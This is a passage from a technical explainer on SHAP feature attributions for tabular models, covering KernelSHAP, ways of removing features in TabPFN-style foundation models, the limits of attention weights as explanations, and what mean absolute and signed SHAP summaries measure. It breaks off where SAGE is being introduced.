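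A foundation model uses the same trained network for every table, so the function SHAP explains is that network together with its context. We can write this function as f(x; D), where D is the set of context rows. With different context rows, the same network can give the same applicant a different prediction and different SHAP values.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP itself, has three steps:

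1. Draw a sample of coalitions. Write each as a string of M ones and zeros, with a one for each known feature and a zero for each absent one.
2. Estimate v(S) for each coalition, usually by filling the gaps from background rows as described earlier.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts v(S) from the ones and zeros. The coefficient of feature j is its estimated SHAP value.

The regression gives each coalition the weight

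$$w(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)} .$$

With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight because they come closest to showing the effect of one feature alone, either when it is added to almost no other features or when it is removed from almost all of them. With these weights, a regression on all the coalitions returns the exact SHAP values.

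KernelSHAP's weight formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions. The method treats their weights as infinite, which forces the intercept to equal the base value and the coefficients to add up to the prediction minus the base value.

The model f = A + B + 2AB from the first section illustrates the regression. For the row with A = 1 and B = 0, the base value is 1.5 and the prediction is 1, so the two coefficients must sum to −0.5. Knowing only A raises the expected output by 1, and knowing only B lowers it by 1. These two coalitions have equal weight, so the regression returns the pair of numbers closest to 1 and −1 that sums to −0.5. That pair is 0.75 and −1.25, the same values as before.

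With many features, KernelSHAP can use only a tiny fraction of the coalitions. For 30 features, 2,000 coalitions are about two in every million. Each estimate therefore contains random error from the choice of coalitions, as well as error from the choice of background rows. The regression forces the estimates to add up to the prediction exactly, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual values are accurate. A better check is to repeat the calculation with a new sample and see how much the values change.

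The cost is also high. With 2,000 coalitions and 100 background rows, one explanation takes 200,000 model evaluations.

### Gradient-based approximations

For a network trained on one table, gradients can be used to approximate SHAP values with less computation. A feature's gradient is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly. Integrated Gradients averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from a reference row to the explained row, then multiplies the average by the feature's total change. The results add up to the difference between the predictions for the two rows. GradientShap averages a similar calculation over many background rows and random points on the lines from those rows to the explained row.

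Integrated Gradients moves all the features together, whereas SHAP switches them one at a time, so the two can disagree when features interact. For example, if f = AB², moving from (0,0) to (1,1) raises the output from 0 to 1. SHAP gives each feature 0.5, because whichever feature switches second causes the whole rise. Integrated Gradients gives A one third and B two thirds. Categorical features can't change gradually, for example from "renter" to "owner", so the gradient has to be taken with respect to the category's vector inside the network.

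The software library PyTorch Tabular offers both methods, along with a third called DeepLift, for most of its networks but not for TabTransformer.

### Three ways to make a feature absent

KernelSHAP requires a value for v(S), and an analyst can make the features outside S absent in at least three ways. Filling puts values from background rows into the explained row and leaves the context alone. Marking also leaves the context alone but replaces the absent values with a "missing" code. Removing deletes the absent columns from both the explained row and the context, so that the model makes its prediction as if the table had never contained them. In symbols,

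$$v_{\text{fill}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[f(x_S,z_{\bar S};D)\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{mark}}(S)=f(x_S,\text{missing};D),\qquad v_{\text{remove}}(S)=f(x_S;D_S)$$

where z is a background row and D_S is the context with only the columns in S and the labels.

*Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (Rundel, Kobialka et al., 2024) introduced the method of removing columns from TabPFN's input table to compute SHAP values. Rundel and colleagues call this "exact retraining" because giving TabPFN a narrower table has the same effect as retraining an ordinary model without the missing columns. TabPFN needs only a new forward pass for each subset of features, while the same calculation for an FT-Transformer with ten features would mean training about a thousand networks.

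Filling in a feature shows how the existing predictor responds when its inputs change, whereas removing it shows what the learning procedure would have predicted without that feature. The duplicated column from the first section shows the difference. Suppose x2 is a copy of x1, the label always equals x1, and the predictor for the full table relies only on x1. The row to explain is (1,1), with a prediction of 1 and a base value of 0.5.

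| How features become absent | Output with only x1 known | Output with only x2 known | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Marking, if the model then uses x2 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marking, if the model then returns the average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Removing | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Filling gives x2 no credit, as marginal SHAP did before. Under removing, x1 is also absent from the context, so the model instead uses x2, which predicts the label perfectly. Both results are correct, but for different questions. A bank can use filling to see that altering the entry in x2 would not change a decision, and removing to see that x2 could support the same decision by itself.

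The effect of marking a feature as missing depends on how the model learned to handle missing values. TabPFN-3 receives an explicit signal for each missing cell. A network trained on a table without missing values cannot have learned what the missing-value code means, so its output may be arbitrary.

Removing the absent columns is closely related to conditional SHAP, and for an ideal learner the two methods agree. An ideal learner's prediction from the columns in S would be the expected label given those columns. Averaging its full prediction over the absent features, given the known ones, produces the same number. With a real model and a limited table, the two methods can differ because the prediction from the narrower table has its own errors.

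Leave-one-covariate-out is a simpler measure that Rundel and colleagues also make practical for TabPFN. It removes one column and records how much the model's accuracy falls. In the example, it would give zero for both x1 and x2, since either copy can replace the other. The SHAP version gives each copy half the credit because it also includes the coalitions in which the other copy is absent.

Rundel and colleagues compared filling in absent features from background rows with removing those features, using three datasets with six features each, few enough to compute exact SHAP values. For the same amount of computation, removing almost always came closer to the exact values and varied less between runs. On one dataset, filling did better when very little computation was allowed. However, the paper defines SHAP values by retraining and treats filling as an approximation. Part of filling's measured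 error therefore comes from this difference in definition, and using more background rows would not reduce that part.

The cost comparison depends on how many rows one wants to explain. In the first TabPFN, the work grows with the number of pairs of rows that attention connects. For N context rows, E rows to explain, K coalitions and n background rows, Rundel and colleagues give the cost as roughly

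$$\text{filling: } N^2+N\,E\,K\,n,\qquad \text{removing: } (N^2+N\,E)\,K .$$

With 1,000 context rows, 1,000 rows to explain, 100 coalitions and 10 background rows, removing the features outside each coalition takes a fifth as much work as filling them in with values from the background rows. With the same settings but only one row to explain, removing takes about 50 times as much work as filling, because the model has to process the whole context again for every coalition.

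### Faster explanations for foundation models

TabPFN-3 reduces the computation by storing intermediate results for the context rows, a technique known as KV caching. The model processes the context once, then computes only what is new for each row it predicts. Prior Labs connects TabPFN to shapiq, a library that estimates SHAP values and interactions. In Prior Labs' tests on large datasets, caching made these calculations more than 120 times as fast. With a context of 200,000 rows and 500 features, explaining one row took 1.08 seconds. Under filling or marking, a stored context remains valid for every coalition. Under removing, each coalition has its own context and requires a separate cache, so caching saves time only when many rows share that cache.

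*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) introduces ShapPFN, a small relative of TabPFN that needs no separate explanation step. The model outputs a base value and one number per feature, and its prediction is the sum of these values.

Any prediction can be written as such a sum in countless ways, so the design alone doesn't produce SHAP values. Sena and Azevedo therefore added a penalty during training. They draw a coalition, fill in the other features from random rows, and compare the average output with the base value plus the numbers for the coalition's features. The penalty is the squared difference, weighted as in KernelSHAP. In effect, they moved KernelSHAP's regression into the network's training, with marginal SHAP as the target.

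ShapPFN's close match with KernelSHAP depended on the penalty. On 14 datasets with few features, the two methods' values agreed with an R² of 0.963 (1 would be perfect agreement) and a cosine similarity of 0.987. The same architecture trained without the penalty had an R² of only 0.179, even though its values also added up to the prediction. For 50 rows per dataset, KernelSHAP took 610 seconds on average and ShapPFN took 0.06.

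ShapPFN lost little accuracy by including the explanation parts. Its average ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.848 across a standard set of classification tasks. A matching network without them also scored 0.848, a random forest 0.851 and the larger TabPFN v2 0.872. Sena and Azevedo left out wider tables because KernelSHAP was too slow to provide a comparison, and they had trained ShapPFN on synthetic tables with only two to five features. ShapPFN's values also explain only its own predictions, so someone who uses TabPFN-3.5 for accuracy can't use them to explain that model's predictions.

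*Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken, 2025) describes NAMformer, a network trained on one table that adds a small separate network for each feature to a design like FT-Transformer. The prediction is the sum of the small networks' outputs and one term from the transformer, which covers the interactions. Randomly switching off parts of the sum during training pushes each small network to learn its feature's own effect. The paper reports the same accuracy as FT-Transformer. A user can plot each feature's effect directly, but the interaction term is a single number that mixes all the features, and dividing it among them would still require a method such as SHAP.

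### Using a foundation model to explain other models

Estimating the expected outputs for conditional SHAP is slow if each coalition needs a newly fitted model. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, use TabPFN to estimate these outputs. The model they explain, f, can be of any type, including a boosted ensemble. The conditional expectation of f(X) given the features in a coalition S is the prediction from those features with the lowest expected squared error, so they give TabPFN a context that contains only the columns in S, with the outputs of f as labels. Rundel and colleagues remove columns in the same way but keep the real outcomes as labels, because they want to explain TabPFN itself.

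Olsen and Christensen also tried marking the absent features as missing, using either an ordinary context or one that includes rows with missing values for every coalition. The second kind of context quickly reaches its size limit. With eight features, there are 254 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so a limit of 50,000 rows leaves about 197 for each.

The methods were tested on simulated data with eight correlated features, for which the true SHAP values could be calculated. Methods that assume normally distributed data did best when the data were normally distributed, but became much worse when the distribution was changed. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. When neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.5 or 0.9, it was also more accurate than methods that generate values for the absent features.

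In tests that also included five real datasets, TabPFN did especially well when the explained model was smooth. For models with abrupt steps, such as boosted trees, it was slightly less accurate than tree-based estimators but much faster. Olsen and Christensen used only tables with few features so that they could evaluate every coalition.

ExplainerPFN estimates SHAP values from only a table of inputs and the model's predictions for them, without running the model. Fonseca and Stoyanovich intend it for cases such as a lender that won't give outsiders access to its model. They generated synthetic tables from random causal graphs, fitted a small neural network to each and computed that network's SHAP values. They trained ExplainerPFN to predict these values from the inputs and the network's predictions. A correction then makes the estimates for each row add up to the prediction minus the base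 value.

Its accuracy was similar to that of methods that receive between two and ten correct SHAP explanations from the model as examples, which is notable for a method with no access to the model. However, no amount of training could enable it to identify which columns a model uses. With the duplicated column, it must give the same explanation for a model that uses only x1 and one that uses only x2, although their marginal SHAP values differ. Fonseca and Stoyanovich accept this and aim for values that are "true to the data". Such values can't show whether a lender's model uses a protected attribute or another column that carries the same information, which auditors often need to know.

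### Why attention weights are no substitute

Transformers compute attention weights for every prediction, so using them as explanations takes little extra computation. *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* does this for FT-Transformer by averaging the weights that the extra token assigns to each feature over all attention heads (the parallel units within a layer), layers and rows. The resulting feature ranking agreed with a permutation test, which shuffles one column at a time, about as well as the ranking from Integrated Gradients did.

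Attention weights provide at most a rough ranking of features. They are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. If income receives a weight of 0.7 for two applicants, it may have raised one applicant's prediction and lowered the other's. Unlike SHAP values, the weights also don't add up to the difference between the prediction and a base value, because they sum to 1 whatever the prediction. A large weight may also have little effect, because the network multiplies it by a vector that can be close to zero.

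After the first layer, each token also contains information from other features, so it is unclear what a weight on "the income token" refers to. TabPFNv2 also combines several columns into one token by default, so a token may not represent a single feature even before the first layer. Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) had to switch this off in *TabPFN-Wide* to study attention by feature.

With that change, their results are the best evidence for using attention to rank features. On synthetic tables with many columns but few informative ones, average attention identified the informative columns about as well as a random forest's importance scores did. The researchers advise caution about applying this to real biomedical data, where features are strongly correlated. The choice of layer also matters. In a test of TabPFN with two informative features and many random ones, *Noise Immunity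 in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found that attention was mainly on the label in layer 3. In the middle layers (6 and 9), it spread across the features and then concentrated on the two informative ones, where it stayed in layer 12.

Faithfulness tests check whether an explanation matches what happens when someone changes the input or the network. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the explanation implied. Raw attention was among the worst of nine methods, because the input with the most attention often counted against the model's answer. Multiplying attention by its gradient, which supplies a sign, reduced the problem considerably. They tested text and image models, but attention weights have no sign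 in any transformer.

Tests on TabPFN itself also show that sharply focused attention can have almost no effect on the output. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, switched off individual attention heads in TabPFN-2.5. On one synthetic dataset, two heads in the first layer focused equally sharply on a few feature tokens. Disabling one changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head on that dataset, while disabling the other changed almost nothing. The experiment used only two synthetic datasets and tested heads, not individual features.

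*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that in layer 9 of TabPFNv2, the attention weights between rows act much like votes from the training rows. A weighted count of those rows' labels had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's predicted probabilities. Making the weights in that layer equal reduced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common class. These weights help identify the training rows behind a prediction, but they don't show which columns made those rows relevant.

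When attention and SHAP disagree, it can be hard to tell which is right. Treviño Gavito and colleagues grouped the columns of their datasets and recorded which group each method ranked highest for each row. SHAP and a gradient method agreed with each other more than with the attention methods. In the forest data, only two attention methods gave much weight to soil type, which clearly separates some of the forest classes. The researchers count this in favour of attention, but a column can separate the classes in the data without the network relying on it. They also say they require an explanation only to be plausible, "not necessarily faithful" to the model.

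## What mean absolute and signed summaries each measure

Explaining 1,000 rows of a table with 30 features produces 30,000 SHAP values, which is too many to read one by one, so analysts plot or average them. Mean absolute SHAP drops the sign of each value before averaging and gives the typical size of a feature's contributions. Mean signed SHAP keeps the signs, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. Neither average shows whether high values of a feature raise the prediction.

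### Four plots and their questions

| Plot | What it draws | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Waterfall plot | The signed SHAP values of one row, stacked from the base value to the prediction | Which features moved this prediction away from the average, and how far? |
| Bar plot | Mean absolute SHAP for each feature | How far does each feature typically move a prediction, in either direction? |
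| Beeswarm plot | One dot per row and feature, placed by signed SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value | How do a feature's contributions vary across rows, and do they go with high or low values? |
| Dependence plot | One dot per row for a single feature, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis | How does the contribution change as the feature's value changes? |

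The shap library's documentation illustrates these plots with XGBoost models that use census data from the 1990s to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In its *beeswarm plot* example, age is the top feature, and the dots for young people have negative SHAP values. The plot lists ten features by default, in order of mean absolute SHAP, so it shows the same ranking as a bar plot would.

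SHAP's bar plot shows mean absolute values when given many rows and signed values when given only one. A bar to the left of zero shows that the values are signed, but if every bar is on the right, the chart could show either kind.

Two people of the same age can have different SHAP values for age because age interacts with other features in the model, so the dots for that age spread out vertically in a dependence plot. According to the page for SHAP's *scatter plot* (the library's name for a dependence plot), the dots would follow the partial dependence line if there were no interactions. That line shows the model's average output when age is set to each value in turn for all background rows. Colouring the dots by a second feature can show whether that feature interacts with age.

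### Three meanings of "direction"

People who ask about a feature's direction may have any of these in mind:

- The sign of one SHAP value, which shows whether the feature moved one prediction above or below the base value.
- Mean signed SHAP over a group of rows, which shows whether the feature moved the group's average prediction above or below the base value.
- The trend, meaning whether SHAP values rise or fall as the feature's value rises.

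Even in a linear model, the sign of a SHAP value can differ from the direction of the feature's effect, because the value depends on how far the feature is from its average (Främling, 2023, *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*). Suppose each year of education adds 0.2 to the log-odds of a high income, and the average is 10 years. Someone with 8 years has a SHAP value of −0.4 for education, and someone with 12 years has +0.4. More education raises the log-odds for everyone, and the first person's value is negative only because they have less education than average.

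The sign of one contribution also doesn't show what would happen if the feature changed. The page for SHAP's *waterfall plot* has an example in which a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers one person's predicted chance of a high income. The dependence plot for the same model shows that small gains have more negative SHAP values than no gain at all, so the example doesn't mean that the model treats capital gains in general as a sign of low income. Explaining this pattern would require a closer look at the data, and the documentation also recommends retraining the model on resampled data to see how uncertain the pattern is.

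### Why signed values average to zero

Mean signed SHAP over a whole dataset is often zero for every feature, whatever the model has learned. With marginal SHAP, it is exactly zero when the explained rows are also the background data.

The proof compares the explained row with one background row at a time, as interventional TreeSHAP does. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* shows that marginal SHAP is the average of these comparisons. Let φ_j(x, z) be feature j's credit when x is the explained row and z is the only background row. This credit is the change in the model's output when feature j switches from z's value to x's, averaged over all orders in which the features can be switched one at a time.

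Now explain z against x instead. Reversing an order of switches leads through the same hybrid rows backwards, so the change at feature j has the same size and the opposite sign. An order and its reverse are equally likely, which gives

$$\phi_j(z,x)=-\phi_j(x,z).$$

If n rows serve both purposes, feature j's mean signed SHAP is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\phi_j(x_i,x_k).$$

Each pair of different rows appears twice in this sum, with opposite signs, and a row compared with itself contributes zero. The total is therefore zero for every feature and every model, whether or not the features are independent.

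The four-row model f = A + B + 2AB shows the cancellation. The table gives A's credit for each explained row against each background row.

| Explained row (A, B) | Against (0,0) | Against (0,1) | Against (1,0) | Against (1,1) | SHAP value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −0.75 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | −1.25 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +0.75 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | +1.25 |

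Every positive entry has a negative partner across the diagonal. A's mean signed SHAP is 0, while its mean absolute SHAP is 1.

Conditional SHAP gives the same result for a different reason. The tower rule of probability states that averaging its conditional expectations over the whole population returns the plain expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]\bigr]=\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

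The average of v(S) over all rows is the base value for every coalition S. Each difference v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) in the SHAP formula therefore averages to zero, and so does the SHAP value. In practice, errors in estimating the conditional expectations can make the average SHAP value differ from zero.

Path-dependent SHAP values don't always average to zero, even over the training rows that supplied the tree's counts. In the two-tree example from the section on tree ensembles, the tree that splits on x1 first gives x1 a mean signed SHAP value of +1.65 and x2 a mean of −1.65 over the 2,500 training rows. The tree that splits on x2 first swaps the two means, so they reflect only the layout of the tree.

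A different background also breaks the cancellation. If the background data for the four-row model were the single row (0,0), the mean signed SHAP value over the four rows would be 0.75 for A and 0.75 for B. Their sum, 1.5, is the average prediction for the explained rows minus the new base value of 0. The mean signed values always add up to this difference, because efficiency holds for every row.

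An analyst who explains test rows against a sample of training rows will usually see mean signed SHAP values that are small but not zero. These means reflect differences between the two sets of rows that affect the model's predictions. A feature whose SHAP values rise strongly with its value can have a mean of almost zero, and ranking features by mean signed SHAP over a whole dataset would mostly reflect chance differences between the samples.

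### Signed averages over a group

Signed averages become informative when the explained rows differ as a group from the background. In the four-row example, the two rows with A = 1 have an average prediction of 2.5, which is 1 above the base value. Mean signed SHAP attributes all of that difference to A.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed SHAP, all four rows | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, all four rows | 1 | 1 |
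| Mean signed SHAP, rows with A = 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, rows with A = 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

B's signed average in this group is zero because half of the group has B = 1, the same share as in the background. Yet B moves each prediction in the group up or down by 1.25, more than A does. Signed averages are the right summary for explaining why the group as a whole scores high, while absolute averages describe how much each feature matters to the individual predictions.

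Some software computes signed group averages without calling them that. When a user selects several rows for the *SHAP Waterfall Plot* in shapviz, an R package for SHAP plots, the function averages their SHAP values and predictions. A waterfall plot of all rejected applicants therefore shows mean signed SHAP values, and a feature that helped half of the applicants and hurt the other half may average to near zero. The SHAP library also has a plot for the difference in mean SHAP values between two groups.

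Fairness audits can use that difference. The demographic parity difference is the gap between two groups' average outputs, such as the average credit scores of women and men. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* explains that the differences in mean SHAP value, summed over all features, equal this gap, so an auditor can see which features account for it. In the four-row example, the gap between the rows with A = 1 and those with A = 0 is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, and all of it comes from A.

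Under marginal SHAP, a zero share for sex doesn't rule out a gap that arises through other columns, such as occupation.

### Importance without a direction

A feature can matter a great deal without having an overall upward or downward trend. Take the function

$$f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1^2-1)+x_2$$

where both features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The function is a sum of one term per feature, and each term averages zero, so the SHAP values are the terms themselves: x1² − 1 for x1 and x2 for x2. Mean absolute SHAP is about 0.97 for x1 and 0.80 for x2, which puts x1 at the top of a bar plot.

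The best straight line through the output as a function of x1 is flat, because raising x1 lowers the prediction when x1 is negative and raises it when x1 is positive, and the two effects cancel. A beeswarm plot would show the highest and lowest values of x1 together on the right and the middle values on the left. A dependence plot would show the whole U-shaped curve.

An interaction can also leave a feature with no overall direction. Suppose f = st, where s and t are independent and each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The base value is 0, and the expected output stays at 0 when only one feature is known. It changes only when both are known, so the two features split the output equally and each has a SHAP value of st/2. Both features have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5.

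Whether s is 1 or −1, its SHAP value is +0.5 in half the rows and −0.5 in the other half. A dependence plot for s would show two clumps of dots at each value of s, with no trend. Colouring the dots by t would separate the clumps and show that s raises the output when t has the same sign. The role of s can't be described without mentioning t, whereas a plot of x1 alone is enough to show x1's curve.

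In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) use essentially the x1² example to prove the general point that one feature can have a higher mean absolute SHAP than another while its linear coefficient is zero. They propose supplementing the usual ranking by fitting a linear regression to the model's predictions, using the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP as inputs. The resulting table lists each feature's SHAP importance next to its coefficient, confidence interval and p-value.

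Two further numbers describe the quality of the regression. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the regression reproduces. Bootstrap stability measures how little the coefficients change when the analyst resamples the explained rows and refits the regression. For f = (x1² − 1) + x2, the coefficient of x1 would be zero and the fidelity would be one third, so the linear summary would miss most of the variation in the model's predictions.

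Kim and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with known feature roles, including linear features, a symmetric curve, an interacting pair and pure noise. Over 100 repetitions, about 56% of the features that SHAP selected had no clear direction. The rank correlation between SHAP importance and coefficient size was only 0.46. The regression always found the right sign for the linear features, and it assigned a strong direction to a directionless feature in about 7% of cases. The researchers designed this mix to separate importance from direction, so the 56% does not measure how common the problem is in practice.

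How much an importance ranking leaves out varies widely between datasets. One study trained random forests on seven real regression datasets, 20 times each. For airfoil noise and power-plant output, the regression coefficients of all selected features had confidence intervals that excluded zero, so their directions were clear, and the features with the highest SHAP importance also had the largest coefficients. For bike rentals, only 64% of the selected features had a clear direction, and the regression reproduced only 40% of the variation in the forests' predictions.

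For California housing prices, the regression had a fidelity of about 0.78, but refitting it on redrawn rows changed the set of coefficients by an average of 65% of its overall size. For airfoil noise, the average change was 8%, even though the fidelity was lower. A possible cause, based on the paper's theory, is that a regression can shift weight between two nearly duplicate features while fitting almost equally well.

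In another experiment, Kim and colleagues kept the real features but generated the outcome from a known function. They then compared the estimated coefficients with those computed from the full sample. The signs always agreed for three of the datasets, but agreed in only 75% of cases for California housing.

A clear coefficient can also mislead, because with enough rows the confidence interval excludes zero even for a feature that raises the prediction over most of its range and lowers it at the end. The p-values also aren't corrected for using SHAP to select the features from the same data. Dependence plots show more than the table when there are only a few important features, but the table is more practical when there are dozens.

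### Rare effects and subgroups

Mean absolute SHAP combines how often a feature matters with how much it matters when it does. For example, a linear model might have two yes-or-no features. One, such as a rare diagnosis, has a coefficient of 10 and is present in 1% of rows. The other has a coefficient of 0.4 and is present in half of the rows. The mean absolute SHAP of each feature is 2|w|p(1 − p), where w is its coefficient and p is the share of rows in which it is present. This is about 0.2 for both features.

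| Summary over rows | Rare feature, coefficient 10 | Common feature, coefficient 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| Root mean square SHAP | 0.995 | 0.200 |
| Maximum absolute SHAP | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| Share of rows where it has the larger SHAP value in size | 1% | 99% |

Främling questions whether mean absolute SHAP measures importance. In decision theory, a feature's importance in a linear model is its coefficient, which doesn't depend on how common the feature is. By that standard, the rare feature is 25 times as important as the common one. Mean absolute SHAP depends on the population as well as the model. In a clinic where half of the patients have the diagnosis, the same coefficient of 10 would give a mean absolute SHAP of 5. Both meanings of "importance" are valid, but a bar plot can't show how much of a feature's score comes from the model and how much from the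 data.

The maximum absolute SHAP value identifies features that have a large effect on at least one prediction. In the census example in SHAP's documentation, age has the largest mean absolute SHAP value, while capital gain has the largest single absolute value. The documentation also warns that the maximum is sensitive to outliers, since one mistyped entry can put a feature at the top. A high percentile avoids this problem but can miss a feature that matters in only a few rows. If a feature's absolute SHAP value is 0.1 in 99% of rows, its 95th percentile is also 0.1, however large the values in the other 1%.

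Root mean square, the square root of the average squared SHAP value, uses all rows but gives large values more weight. It equals the standard deviation of the feature's SHAP values when mean signed SHAP is zero. *CIMLA* (Dibaeinia and Sinha, 2023) uses it to compare gene regulation in two populations, such as people with and without Alzheimer's disease. It trains one model on each population, calculates the difference between the two models' SHAP values for each regulator gene in every sample, and takes the root mean square of those differences.

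In an early comparison of such statistics on real models, *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) ranked features by mean absolute SHAP and by three alternatives: the full range of SHAP values, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and the share of rows in which a feature is among the top three. One model used the Adult census data to predict income, and the other used NHANES, an American health survey, to predict the risk of death.

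In the income model, capital gain ranked third by mean absolute SHAP (0.73) but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a lower mean absolute SHAP (0.43) but was in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP but second by range, because of a few extreme values. In the health model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count still ranked highly once the extremes were excluded, so its influence extended to more patients.

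Okeson and colleagues also interviewed ten developers, all of whom used rankings by mean absolute SHAP in their work. Seven of them then examined one of the two models, first with the usual plots and then with all four rankings. Five looked for disagreements between the rankings to find surprising behaviour or errors. One found patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, probably a missing or mistyped value. Several became less sure of their initial conclusions about the model, which the researchers saw as good, and some worried about the extra time. Because only seven people took part and the extra rankings always came last, the study can't establish that the rankings helped developers understand the models more accurately.

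A mean can also hide a subgroup. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is 1 in a tenth of the rows and 0.1 in the rest, the overall bar shows 0.19, close to the majority's 0.1. The shap library can draw separate bars for chosen groups, such as men and women, or use a decision tree to find groups with different SHAP values. For the census data, the tree separates people with high capital gains from those with low ones.

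Separate bars for each group still use the original background unless the analyst recomputes the SHAP values. For the two rows with A = 1 in the four-row example, mean absolute SHAP is 1 for A and 1.25 for B against the full background. If those two rows also serve as the background, the mean for A falls to 0, because A is the same in both rows, and the mean for B rises to 1.5. The recomputed values explain differences within the group and no longer show what sets the group apart from the other rows.

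### Cancellation inside a single SHAP value

Taking absolute values before averaging prevents SHAP values in different rows from cancelling each other, but a feature's own effect and its share of interactions can still cancel within a single SHAP value. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, separate these parts by writing the model as a sum of main effects, two-way interactions and higher interactions. A feature's marginal SHAP value is then its main effect, plus half of each two-way interaction that includes it, a third of each three-way interaction that includes it, and so on.

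Their example is the function x1 + x2 + 2x1x2, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1 and the correlation between them is 0.3. The SHAP value of x1 is then

$$\phi_1=x_1+x_1x_2-0.3 .$$

For the row with x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7, the SHAP value of x1 is exactly zero because the main effect contributes +0.4 and the interaction contributes −0.4. A waterfall plot would show no contribution from x1, although raising x1 by 1 in this row would lower the output by 0.4.

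Such cancellation also occurs in mean absolute SHAP. In the four-row model, A's main effect is +1 when A = 1 and −1 when A = 0, and its share of the interaction is +0.25 or −0.25. The interaction increases the magnitude of A's SHAP value in two rows and decreases it equally in the other two, so the mean absolute value is 1. The model 2A + 2B − 0.5 has no interaction but gives both features the same mean absolute SHAP values as the four-row model, so a bar plot can't distinguish the two models.

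Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each part before adding them up. In the four-row model, this gives A a score of 1.25, of which 0.25 comes from the interaction. They also display the parts separately. In an XGBoost model of bike rentals, the working-day feature has no main effect but interacts strongly with the hour, since more people rent bikes in the morning on working days. An ordinary bar plot would give working day a single bar, without showing that its influence depends entirely on other features.

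Hiabu and colleagues acknowledge that the new score has no axiomatic basis. The number of parts also grows exponentially with the order of the interactions, so the full calculation is practical for shallow trees, where few features occur together, but not for a transformer with many columns. Partial remedies are easier to use. shapviz's *SHAP Dependence Plot* can show a feature's main effect or an interaction alone if SHAP interaction values are available, and shapiq draws beeswarm plots of interactions.

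### One category spread over several columns

Many models receive a category as several yes-or-no columns, called one-hot columns. A region with three possible values becomes the columns "north", "south" and "west", and exactly one of them is 1 in each row. To report one importance score for region, an analyst has to combine the SHAP values of the three columns, and the result depends on whether the analyst adds them before or after taking absolute values.

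Suppose the three regions are equally common and a linear model adds 2 for north, 1 for south and 0 for west.

| Row's region | SHAP value of "north" | SHAP value of "south" | SHAP value of "west" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | +1.33 | −0.33 | 0 | +1 |
| South | −0.67 | +0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| West | −0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −1 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.67 |

Adding the three region columns' SHAP values within each row before taking absolute values gives region a mean absolute SHAP of 0.67. Adding the three columns' mean absolute values gives 1.33, twice as much, because it counts contributions that cancel within each row. For example, a person from the south gets −0.67 for not being from the north and +0.67 for being from the south, and ends up at the average.

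Adding the three columns' SHAP values before taking the absolute value is better for comparing region with an ordinary column such as income, because the result measures how far knowing the region moves a prediction. The sum is still only approximate when the columns interact with other features. Marginal SHAP switches the three columns separately, so it evaluates the model on rows that place a person in two regions or in none. Treating the three columns as one feature when computing SHAP values avoids these impossible rows.

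The same choice arises with columns that record whether a value was missing. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) merges the contributions of these columns with those of the original features, then combines the rankings from a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost. When the contributions of the missingness column and the filled-in value have opposite signs, such a ranking can change depending on whether they are added before or after taking absolute values.

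### Measuring accuracy instead of output

All the summaries so far describe the model's output, and none of them uses the true outcomes. A feature that only adds noise to the predictions can therefore look important. SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) measures how much each feature contributes to the model's accuracy. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the value of a coalition as the reduction in expected loss when the features in S become known:

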